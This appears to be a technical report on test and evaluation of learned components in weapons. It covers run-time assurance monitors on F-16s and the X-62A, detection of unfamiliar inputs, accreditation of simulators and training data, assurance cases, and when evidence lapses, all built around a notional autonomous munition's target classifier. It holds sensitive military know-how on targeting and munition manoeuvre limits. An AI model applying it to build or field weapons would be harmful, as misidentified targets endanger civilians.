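Real backups take time to respond. With a delay of τ seconds, the condition becomes d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a), so a half-second delay raises the minimum switching distance from 40 metres to 50. If a drone starts 200 metres from the boundary and holds its speed, the monitor must therefore switch within 7.5 seconds. If the condition left out the delay, the monitor could switch as late as 8 seconds, and the drone would then cross the boundary at 10 metres a second.

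The calculation also fails if the drone brakes more slowly than the model assumes. If a tailwind cut the braking rate from 5 to 4, the drone would need 60 metres to stop instead of 50. Engineers allow for this with a buffer, but a bigger buffer makes the backup take over more often when it isn't needed.

A winged munition can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller has to turn it. The radius of the turn is v²/a, where a is now the sideways acceleration. If the munition is flying straight at a boundary at 200 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 40 metres per second squared, it must start turning at least 1,000 metres away.

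### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used this kind of design on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned component. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

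Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a student who passed out in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. The count of saves can't confirm that figure because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

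The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting rule, a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Auto GCAS therefore has both an earliest and a latest acceptable moment to switch.

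Auto GCAS is good evidence that the design works when simple geometry defines the danger. The danger in this case is terrain, which doesn't move, and the aircraft carries a map of it.

### ASTM F3269 and the Pentagon's guidebooks

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is the main civil standard for run-time assurance. ASTM first published it in 2017, with uncrewed aircraft in mind. The standard uses "complex function" to mean any part that engineers haven't developed to the usual aviation standards, including a neural network. To the monitor, switch and backup, it adds an input manager that checks sensor data before the other parts use them, because a monitor can't protect the aircraft if its position data are wrong.

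The designer sets outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. For the drone, the bound is the edge of the area and the threshold is the stopping distance. The designer also has to calculate where the protection works:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one backup can keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. The system is protected only in conditions that fall within both an R and an M, and the standard forbids using it in any others.

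Backup controllers can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its authorised area. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by flying across the boundary. A single backup that considers both dangers could do better, but it costs more to develop.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts need as much assurance as the learned component would have needed. If a failure could be catastrophic, engineers must develop the monitor to the strictest level. They can do this because methods such as MC/DC work on the monitor, which is ordinary code. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) gives this as a reason to use the design, since code coverage reveals little about a neural network.

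The Department of Defense guidebook on AI describes a similar architecture, in which a decision module chooses between a learned model and a less capable but more dependable alternative. Testers have to verify that the module can determine in real time when the learned model is trustworthy, that it switches promptly in both directions, and that the alternative performs the mission adequately. If the alternative is a person, they must also check that person's attention, fatigue and response time. The guidebook warns that this architecture can complicate testing considerably, because the extra parts can fail in their own ways.

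The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls run-time assurance a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy. It recommends the method partly because testers can try riskier manoeuvres when the wrapper will intervene to keep the vehicle safe. It also says that defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The drone's boundary involves only distance and speed, but a real one might also include height, heading, wind and the positions of other aircraft.

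### Results from flight tests

Some designs use a filter that adjusts an unsafe command instead of switching to a backup. If the drone's policy commanded full acceleration at 43 metres, the filter would allow just under 2.5 metres per second squared, the most that passes the check. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a filter on VISTA, a modified F-16 that AI agents have also flown (DARPA, 2026). As the aircraft approached a virtual boundary, the filter gained authority and turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll aggressively towards the boundary, but the filter reduced the pilot's commands and the aircraft stayed on the safe side.

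In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a script commanded a real drone to fly to a point 30 metres outside its permitted area. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. The test did not include a learned policy issuing such a command, although a sound monitor should treat commands from every source alike.

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a demonstration in which drones stood in for spacecraft and a monitor limited the positions and velocities that the learned controllers could reach. Cofer describes another in which Collins's monitor predicted an aircraft's path under a Boeing neural network's avoidance plan and under a backup plan, then chose between them. The team also tried the monitor with an intentionally defective network, which is a good test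 because a good network may seldom trigger the monitor.

Flight-test conditions can be much easier than combat. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a US Air Force experiment in which a neural network flies one aircraft as wingman to another. The plan allowed only two aircraft, in daylight and good visibility, with no adversary. A safety pilot would be ready to take over throughout.

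### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check the network's inputs. The Department of Defense suggests that the decision module check whether an input lies outside the range of the training data and whether a tiny change to it would alter the output. The second check concerns a form of local robustness. A verifier may take minutes to prove this property for one image, so a munition in flight would need a rougher check.

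Detectors of unfamiliar input usually calculate a score for each image, such as the classifier's confidence or surprise adequacy, which is based on neuron activations, and flag the image if the score passes a threshold. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018) tested two detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with each detector set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The simpler detector, which used the network's confidence, also accepted 34.7% of images from TinyImageNet, which it should have flagged. The paper's improved version accepted 4.3%.

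Even the better rates would produce many false alarms in a munition. If ten of every 1,000 vehicles were unfamiliar, the detector would flag nine or ten of them. It would also flag about 50 of the 990 familiar ones, so roughly five flags in six would be false. The real error rates could easily be worse, because a bus with an unusual roof rack differs from the training images much less than one photograph collection differs from another.

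Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. The classifier may label a strange vehicle correctly, or mistake an ordinary bus at dusk for a target even though the training data contained many such buses. The detector would miss the error with the bus, which is more dangerous than flagging the correctly labelled vehicle.

### What simple code cannot check

Simple code can check whether the notional munition is inside its authorised area, above its minimum height and within its permitted time, but not whether the object in view is a lawful target. For that, the monitor would have to tell a bus from a tank reliably, which is the same problem the classifier is meant to solve. Lawfulness can also depend on facts that are not in the image, such as whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or refugees.

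Designers can restrict the munition's attacks to an authorised area, and simple code can enforce that limit. A false label does less harm if the area contains no civilian traffic, but the safety claim then depends on intelligence about who is there, and that intelligence may be hours old.

Another option is to add a second sensor, such as a radar, and attack only when both agree. If the classifier errs once in 1,000 presentations and the radar misses a tenth of those errors, the combined error rate is one in 10,000. But the two sensors may fail together, as voting classifiers can. Testers would need to see the radar catch 29 classifier errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than a tenth. Collecting that many errors would take about 29,000 presentations.

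### False trips and missing fallbacks

An unnecessary pull-up takes a few seconds of an F-16 pilot's time, whereas a munition that aborts without cause may be lost. If the munition's monitor made ten checks a second during a five-minute flight, and each check had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, about 26% of flights would end in a needless abort. Keeping that share below 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 300,000 per check.

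One remedy is to return control to the learned component once the danger has passed. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network and retrains it during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe choices. Returning control makes sense for a drone that can circle and try again, but retraining in flight is much harder to accept in a weapon because testers would have no evidence about the new parameters.

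A backup can also be needlessly conservative because engineers chose it for being easy to prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows a backup that nobody has proved safe, even another neural network, because checks during operation replace the proof. When an unproven backup fails to find a new safe plan, the vehicle can follow the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands to a group of F-16s, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

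None of this helps when no safe plan exists. Suppose a munition is diving vertically at 300 metres per second and can pull up at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity. It needs 900 metres to level out, so in the last three seconds the monitor cannot keep it from hitting the ground. The munition could still disarm its warhead or steer away from a bus, but it can move the impact point by only about 50 metres with one second left, and about 12 metres with half a second left.

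The designer can require every check to pass before the munition drops below 900 metres, while it can still abandon the attack. This fits the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, which requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the commander's intended time to seek further orders or end the engagement. But it also means deciding from further away. A vehicle is a third as wide in the image at 900 metres as at 300, so the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

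## Accrediting simulations, data and the finished component

Scenario search and rare-event estimation are no more reliable than the simulator they use. Before US testers can use simulated results in place of live ones, an official must accredit the simulator for that use. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), covers all simulations and associated data that support the department's decisions. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) adds procedures for simulations that substitute for live operational and live-fire tests.

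### Accrediting a simulator, from intended use to decision

Suppose testers want to use an infrared scene generator to test the notional classifier.

Accrediting a simulation starts with writing down its intended use. Under Instruction 5000.61, this statement should cover the class of problem, how testers will apply the simulation, and what kind of output they want. A usable statement might be "estimate the share of vehicles the classifier labels correctly, for each combination of range and smoke, to inform the decision to field the munition", whereas "testing the seeker" would be too vague.

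The next step is to set the acceptability criteria, including the tolerable level of uncertainty. For operational testing, the armed service's operational test agency sets these criteria and later makes the accreditation decision. It might require simulated and live accuracy to differ by less than five percentage points in each of the six combinations of range and smoke. Under the manual, the agency writes this plan at the beginning. If it waited until it had seen a seven-point gap, a programme behind schedule would have a strong reason to argue that seven points was acceptable.

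Verification checks that the simulator matches its designers' specification. Engineers might confirm that a bus looks half as wide at two kilometres as at one, or that the smoke setting dims the image by the specified amount. They can do this without live data.

Validation checks whether the simulator represents the real world well enough for the intended use. The validation plan has to list the measures testers will compare, the conditions they will vary, and any conditions they will hold fixed that could affect the results. It also has to justify the number of live and simulated trials. Testers may not validate a simulator with data that engineers used to build or tune it. For example, if engineers adjusted the temperature of simulated bus windows until the simulator's output matched 200 live images, testers need other images for validation.

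Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency, rather than the tester, is the final validation authority for simulated foreign forces, which would include the heat patterns of an enemy's tanks and rocket launchers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain.

Finally, the test agency decides whether to accredit the simulator, and for which part of the operating envelope. It might accept the scene generator at short and medium range but exclude long range in smoke because testers collected only six live presentations there. For programmes overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the agency must make this decision before the runs that count towards the evaluation, unless the director grants a waiver.

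The paperwork follows Military Standard 3022, the Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008), which the department reissued in 2012. It has templates for an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, and a report on each. Instruction 5000.61 only recommends the templates, but the manual requires verification and validation plans to follow the standard's outline.

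### "No significant difference" and "close enough"

Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 50 live presentations correctly (80%) and 45 of 50 simulated ones (90%). An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. This result does not show that the simulator is valid, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +24 percentage points, and the simulator could therefore be overstating accuracy by 24 points. The difference is not significant mainly because the samples are small, so an analyst who wanted the simulator to pass could improve its chances by collecting less data.

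An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the simulator:

1. Choose the largest acceptable difference before the trials. Here it is five points.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between simulated and live accuracy.
3. Accept the simulator only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5.

A 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side, so a simulator whose true error is five points or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

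The two tests can disagree in either direction. Suppose testers run 2,000 live and 2,000 simulated presentations, and accuracy is 87% live and 90% simulated. The difference is highly significant (p is about 0.003), but its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points, so the simulator is close enough for this use. Every simulator differs from reality in some way, and a large enough test will always detect the difference. The Department of Defense manual requires programmes to quantify the uncertainty and justify the sample size, but lets them choose the statistical method.

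Showing that simulated accuracy is close to live accuracy takes a lot of live data. If the simulator matches live accuracy exactly, accuracy is 90% and simulated runs are unlimited, testers need about 309 live presentations for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. Testing six combinations of range and smoke would take 1,854 in total. If the simulator overstates accuracy by two percentage points, each combination needs about 726.

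Testers also have to compare results condition by condition, because errors can cancel out:

| | Live accuracy | Simulated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No smoke | 95% | 90% |
| Smoke | 75% | 80% |
| Average | 85% | 85% |

This simulator gets the average exactly right but halves the effect of smoke, from 20 points to 10. Testers can look for such errors by adding "live or simulated" as a factor in a logistic regression.

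A simulator that matches live accuracy in every condition may still be unsuitable for a different use. Suppose testers recreate 100 live scenes, and the classifier gets ten wrong on the range and ten wrong in the simulator, but not the same ten. The simulator would be suitable for estimating average accuracy but not for finding the scenes that cause failures. A team that accredited it for estimating accuracy would therefore need new evidence before using it to search for those scenes.

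The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers add runs, from systematic uncertainty, which doesn't. In 10,000 simulated presentations with 90% accuracy, the statistical uncertainty is about 0.6 points either way. But if validation showed only that the simulator is within five points of reality, live accuracy could be from about 84% to 96%, and reporting only the 0.6-point margin would be badly misleading.

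A five-point margin is also far too wide for the notional limit of one false target in 1,000 (0.1%), where a sensible margin might be 0.05 percentage points. If the live and simulated rates were both exactly 0.1%, showing that they were within that margin of each other would take about 34,000 live presentations. Demonstrating the limit directly would take 2,995, so for very rare errors, validating the simulator can require more live testing than doing without it.

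### Where live data run out

Testers will never have live data for every condition, since one reason to simulate is that some situations are too dangerous, expensive or numerous to stage. The manual lists partial substitutes, such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed simulation, and checks on how much each assumption affects the results. Testers can also validate a simulator's parts separately, or use physical laws to extrapolate. But the department warns that missing live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions.

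The Department of Defense states in its guidebook on developmental testing of AI that methods exist for validating a simulation with relatively few live results, but that they cannot validate it for conditions where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. In a nonlinear system, a small change in conditions might cause a large change in the result.

Suppose the classifier has learned to recognise buses mainly by their wheels, which are one metre across. Each pixel of the real camera covers 0.4 metres per kilometre of range, so beyond 2.5 kilometres a wheel is smaller than a pixel and accuracy collapses. The simulated camera is slightly too sharp, at 0.3 metres per kilometre, so simulated accuracy does not collapse until 3.3 kilometres. Live and simulated accuracy could therefore agree well at one and two kilometres but differ greatly at three. Physics can predict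 how much smoke dims an image at three kilometres, but not how the dimming will affect the network's accuracy.

A simulator that worked well for an older seeker may also be inadequate for a learned one. Conventional tracking software might use only a few features chosen by its programmers, such as the brightest spot in the image, and the scene generator needs to reproduce only those features accurately. A network can use any pattern in the pixels that helped during training, including ones people would never notice. If the generator leaves out the camera's faint noise pattern, a person would still recognize the bus, but the classifier might not. The guidebook therefore says that simulations accredited for traditional software will probably need more testing before they can drive a learned component, and warns that this testing may fail.

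Timing can cause the same problem. At 30 frames a second, a lorry moving at 15 metres per second travels half a metre between frames. If the simulator drops a frame, the lorry jumps a metre, and a learned tracker may react as if the lorry had doubled its speed. Smoke takes longer to render, so a slow simulator might drop frames mainly in smoky scenes. Testers would then blame the smoke for tracking errors caused by the dropped frames.

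The most faithful simulations run the weapon's actual software in real time, and the guidebook warns that using anything other than the intended operating system and processors risks missing important failures. The government must also have the rights to use that software. To control the cost, engineers can check a fast, simple simulation against a slower, more detailed one, and check the detailed one against live trials.

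### Accrediting the data

In its guidebook, the department applies Instruction 5000.61 to learned components, so the images used to train and test a classifier also need accreditation.

Verifying a dataset means checking whether the files and labels are correct, whether there are enough of them, and whether anyone has tampered with them. Validating it means checking whether the data suit the mission, for instance whether there are enough night images for a munition that flies at night. Accrediting it means deciding which uses it is good enough for. The guidebook recommends a data card for each dataset, which records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, every change since, and any known weaknesses.

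If two experts re-examine 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the share of wrong labels in the full set could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. That error rate might be acceptable for training images but not for the test set, so people should check every test label and, ideally, trace it to a record of which vehicle was parked at the location shown.

The department expects testers to insist on being the accreditation authority for the independent test data. This is sensible because developers have an interest in an easy test. But when the guidebook came out in February 2025, there was no official guidance on how to meet the data requirement and no published procedure for accrediting the trained network.

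Synthetic data are harder to accredit. Developers with few real images of buses at night may generate more, but a network trained on the synthetic images will work on real buses only if those images share the patterns it relies on. Nobody knows in advance which patterns those will be. If all the night-time buses in the training set are synthetic and all the night-time tanks are real, the network could learn to identify buses by the generator's slightly smooth texture. It could then score perfectly on similar images but misclassify a real bus as a tank.

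The guidebook suggests comparing real and synthetic images with principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a set of images varies. If real images vary mostly in background heat and synthetic ones mostly in the angle of the vehicle, the generator is probably wrong. A match is weaker evidence that the generator is right, because the analysis concentrates on large variations and a network may use small ones. A stricter check is to train a second network to tell real images from synthetic ones. If it succeeds almost every time, the target classifier could learn the same difference.

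Developers should track accuracy on synthetic and real images separately during training. A classifier that reaches 97% on synthetic images and 85% on real ones has probably learned features specific to the generator's images. I would use real images for the independent test set wherever possible, because a test may not reveal the generator's faults if the same generator made both the training and the test images. The simulator that produced the images may also need its own accreditation for that purpose.

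### An assurance case for the notional classifier

By this stage the test team has evidence on different questions. An assurance case is a structured argument that links this evidence to a claim about the system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them. The paper is about AI agents and excludes classical machine learning, but this structure suits a classifier equally well.

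The top claim for the notional munition might be that, within its operating envelope, it attacks the targets it was sent to attack and wrongly labels no more than one non-target in 1,000. A short case could support it like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the envelope and have correct labels | All 165 two-way combinations present; label checks | A factor that nobody listed, such as snow |
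| The average false-target rate is at most one in 1,000 | 2,995 independent live presentations without a false target | A different mix of conditions in war |
| The classifier recognises enough real targets | Designed experiment with live trials | New camouflage |
| No listed condition is far worse than the average | Designed experiment; scenario search, with failures replayed on a range | A failure that neither method came near |
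| Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | Formal proofs for the test images | Larger changes, such as new paint |
| The munition acts correctly on the label it receives | MC/DC tests of the code around the network | A wrong label |
| The munition stays inside its authorised area | Proof and flight tests of the run-time monitor | Wrong position data |
| The simulator is accurate enough for the search | Accreditation report | Conditions without live data |

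Neuron coverage is not in the table because it wouldn't support any of these claims. Rare-failure estimation could reduce the number of live presentations needed to support the second claim, but the case would then need an additional claim that the prior confidence was justified.

The argument has to give the reasons each piece of evidence supports its claim. For the 2,995 presentations, this means showing that testers used the same parameters and processor as the fielded munition, that the vehicles and weather resembled those of a real campaign, and that the presentations were independent. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only an appearance of assurance. Testers could complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same results in combat.

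The weakest part of this case is the claim that no condition is far worse than the average, because the demonstration test measures only the average and the search can miss a bad condition. An honest case would include this weakness and a list of every failure the search found.

The eight claims together also warrant less confidence than each one does alone. If an official thought each claim was 95% likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance of all eight being true would be only 66%.

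### The British approach, the US framework and MLTE

JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI in defence, is a set of rules and not a technical method. British military engineers have long written safety cases, which are assurance cases limited to safety, and AMLAS gives them a way to write the part about a learned component. Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, in 2021. It has six stages:

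1. Scope: describe the component's role and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Requirements: turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Data: show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: justify the type of model and the way developers trained it.
5. Verification: test the model or prove properties of it, using data that developers did not use.
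6. Deployment: show that the component still works inside the full system, and plan how to detect its errors.

Each stage has a template for the argument. For the notional munition, the first two stages would turn "do not attack civilian vehicles" into the limit of one false target in 1,000 presentations. AMLAS doesn't specify that number, and it requires engineers to have already analysed the hazards of the whole system. Because AMLAS deals with safety, it wouldn't naturally cover the claim that the munition recognises enough real targets.

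In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, propose a broader approach for the US Department of Defense that covers effectiveness as well as risk. Their top claim is that, within its defined scope, the system must achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. In three phases, developers prepare by writing claims and a plan, establish assurance through repeated assessment and improvement, and maintain it after fielding.

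The framework's main advantage is that it combines safety, security and legal evidence in one argument. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both could be satisfied without noticing that a printed patch can fool the camera and make the robot move dangerously. The framework also lets programmes reuse existing reports to avoid repeating tests. But it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, test methods or roles, and its developers acknowledge that it needs more detail for practical use. AMLAS would give the notional classifier's engineers much more practical guidance.

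MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation) is an open-source process and software tool for testing components. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) added a list of 30 testable qualities in seven categories, condensed from 163 entries in three international standards and two studies. Developers use the list to agree requirements with the people building the rest of the system, then look in a catalogue for example test code for each quality. For the notional munition, the list might prompt someone to ask how quickly the classifier must return a label and how much memory it may use.

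The tool addresses a real gap, but there is little evidence of how large the gap is. In a survey of 22 practitioners, measures of predictive quality such as accuracy made up about 19% of the answers about which properties to test. Latency and bias each made up about 6%, and most other properties came up only once or twice. Lewis and colleagues take this as evidence that testing today focuses on accuracy, but the question covered what people test "or should" test, so the answers mix practice with opinion.

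These approaches fit together fairly well. A weapons programme can use MLTE to help produce test results for a component, AMLAS to organise those results into a safety argument, and the US framework to combine that argument with evidence about the rest of the weapon. MLTE results alone would not make an adequate case for the munition, because many of the claims in the table concern things outside the network.

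### Do assurance cases invite one-sided argument?

The usual criticism of assurance cases is that their writers set out to show that a system is safe, and so look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe. A contractor who is paid on delivery has even more reason to favor evidence that the system is safe.

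The Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 is the standard example of an aircraft lost despite having a safety case. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft.

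Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter and clearer ones, renamed "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Other defenders propose writing the doubts into the case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, for example, have engineers record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and then answer each with evidence or accept it openly as a remaining risk. A defeater for the notional munition might be "every bus in the trials came from the same manufacturer". Testers could answer it by filming buses from other manufacturers, or the official could limit where the army uses the munition.

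Defenders can also reply that the bias exists without an assurance case. A contractor can choose favourable tests and submit the reports with no overall argument, which is harder to criticise because nobody has written down why the tests are supposed to be enough.

I find these replies convincing only if someone independent has the time and money to attack the case. A reviewer who just reads it will mostly see what its writers chose to include. For the notional munition, the reviewers should have their own test images, their own run of the scenario search, and enough range time to try the scenes that worry them. Kapusta and colleagues require review by "appropriate stakeholders" but let each programme choose them, so their framework doesn't by itself prevent a programme from choosing sympathetic reviewers.

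### What makes the evidence lapse

An assurance case applies to one version of a component in one use. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to review previously accepted data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. Deciding which changes matter was already difficult for conventional simulations, and *Defining the Meaning of a Major Modeling and Simulation Change* (Petty, Alldredge and colleagues, 2012) reports a project devoted to the problem. It is harder for learned components because developers change them so often. The department's guidebook leaves accreditors to judge which revised models need revalidation.

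For the notional classifier, a reasonable rule is that any change to the parameters ends the direct evidence about the network. Other changes affect different parts of the case:

| Change | What lapses | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or compressing the network | Trials, searches and proofs of the network | Tests of the surrounding code and the monitor; accreditation of unchanged data |
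| New camera or image processing | Nearly all evidence about recognition, including the simulator's accreditation | Tests of unchanged code |
| New processor | Proofs and trials, until engineers show that its outputs match | Accreditation of the data |
| Higher score needed for a "target" label | Both error rates | The recorded scores, from which testers can recalculate them |
| Use in snow | Nothing within the old envelope | All of it, but none applies to snow |

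Recalculating the test results after changing the threshold is fair only if engineers chose the new threshold without looking at those results. If they raised it just enough to remove the one false target in the trials, they have tuned the classifier to the test and need to retest it with new presentations.

Results from earlier versions can still count towards prior confidence in a retrained version, as in the conservative Bayesian method. Kapusta and colleagues treat retraining as an ordinary modification that programmes should manage through a procedure agreed in advance, with a reassessment after any major change. This is practical as long as the procedure specifies how many new presentations each kind of retraining requires.

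The evidence can also expire even if nobody has modified the munition. The enemy may repaint its vehicles, or buses of a new design may appear on the roads. Richard and colleagues suggest governing such uncertainty with expiry conditions and a named owner. For the notional classifier, the case might expire after a year, or as soon as reconnaissance shows that one vehicle in 20 is a type missing from the test data. A named officer would have to check for these conditions and have the authority to withdraw the munition.

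## Use of these methods in weapons programmes

Militaries have taken up some of these methods much further than others. Four grades of maturity make the differences easier to see:

- **Studied on benchmarks:** researchers have tried the method on public datasets, simulators or small networks.
- **Demonstrated on military hardware:** a team has used it on a real military aircraft, vehicle or weapon.
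- **Recommended in official guidance:** a defence ministry advises or requires testers to use it.
- **Routinely used to accept fielded weapons:** programmes regularly rely on the results when they decide to put a weapon into service.

The table grades each method by the public evidence of its use on learned components. A method can skip a grade, because a guidebook may recommend one that nobody has yet demonstrated on a weapon.

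| Method | Grade for learned components | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Recommended, for the code around the network | The Pentagon's AI guidebook keeps standard software testing for hand-written parts |
| Neuron coverage | Studied | Digit and photograph classifiers |
| Combinatorial testing | Studied | Digits, public data tables and satellite photographs |
| Designed experiments | Recommended | Pentagon test-office policy; already normal for ordinary weapons |
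| Scenario search | Demonstrated, but on hand-written software | Underwater vehicle trials at Keyport in 2017 |
| Statistical demonstration | Recommended | The Pentagon's manual on testing AI; already normal for the reliability of ordinary weapons |
| Rare-failure estimation | Studied | Simulated aircraft, a runway detector and robots |
| Formal verification | Recommended | The AI guidebook; proofs for prototype collision-avoidance networks and small image classifiers |
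| Run-time assurance | Demonstrated and recommended | The X-62A test aircraft; two Pentagon guidebooks |
| Accreditation | Recommended for data, required for simulations | Pentagon instruction and manuals, but no published procedure for a trained network as of February 2025 |

There is no clear public evidence that any of these methods is routinely used to accept learned components in fielded weapons. Classified programmes may have gone further. A programme would have good reasons to keep its results secret whether it had run 30 independent trials of a seeker or 3,000, so secrecy reveals little about how well it tested its weapon.

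Press reports also use "AI" and "autonomous" for hand-written software, such as the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system and the vehicle software at Keyport. The records of these two systems are evidence for the test methods, but not for neural networks.

### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. It is the best-documented military aircraft to fly under a learned policy. The agents that flew it came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and used simulated weapons.

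Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company, one of several suppliers, tested its agents first in simulation, then on real aircraft hardware on the ground, and only then in supervised flight. An agent was expected to win more than 90% of its offensive fights and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. Engineers also measured how smoothly it flew and how accurately it used its gun. In flight, the team would break off a fight if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

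Those percentages apply to simulated fights, although they resemble the pass rule of a demonstration test, and the simulation had gaps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that it had no rules against overloading the airframe until the team added them before the live flights. After the first flights, the programme's manager said that some results had differed from simulation (DARPA, 2023). According to Shield AI, pilots on early test flights noticed that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training.

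The agents apparently flew without having been formally verified. A Department of Defense statement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), says the work was done "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". The statement says the team developed new ways to test whether agents avoided collisions and obeyed rules on where they could fire, but it doesn't describe the tests.

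The team changed the software often during flight testing. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, and could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that by September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight.

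A run-time monitor made this pace possible. The X-62A's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The system was already proven by the end of the 1990s, and the school left it unchanged for the AI flights. The school's chief test pilot called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The safety argument depended on the monitor and the pilot, so it applied to each new agent.

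In September 2023 an AI agent flew dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed. The safety pilots didn't have to disengage the AI during the dogfights, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the AI broke no training rules. The Air Force classified the results.

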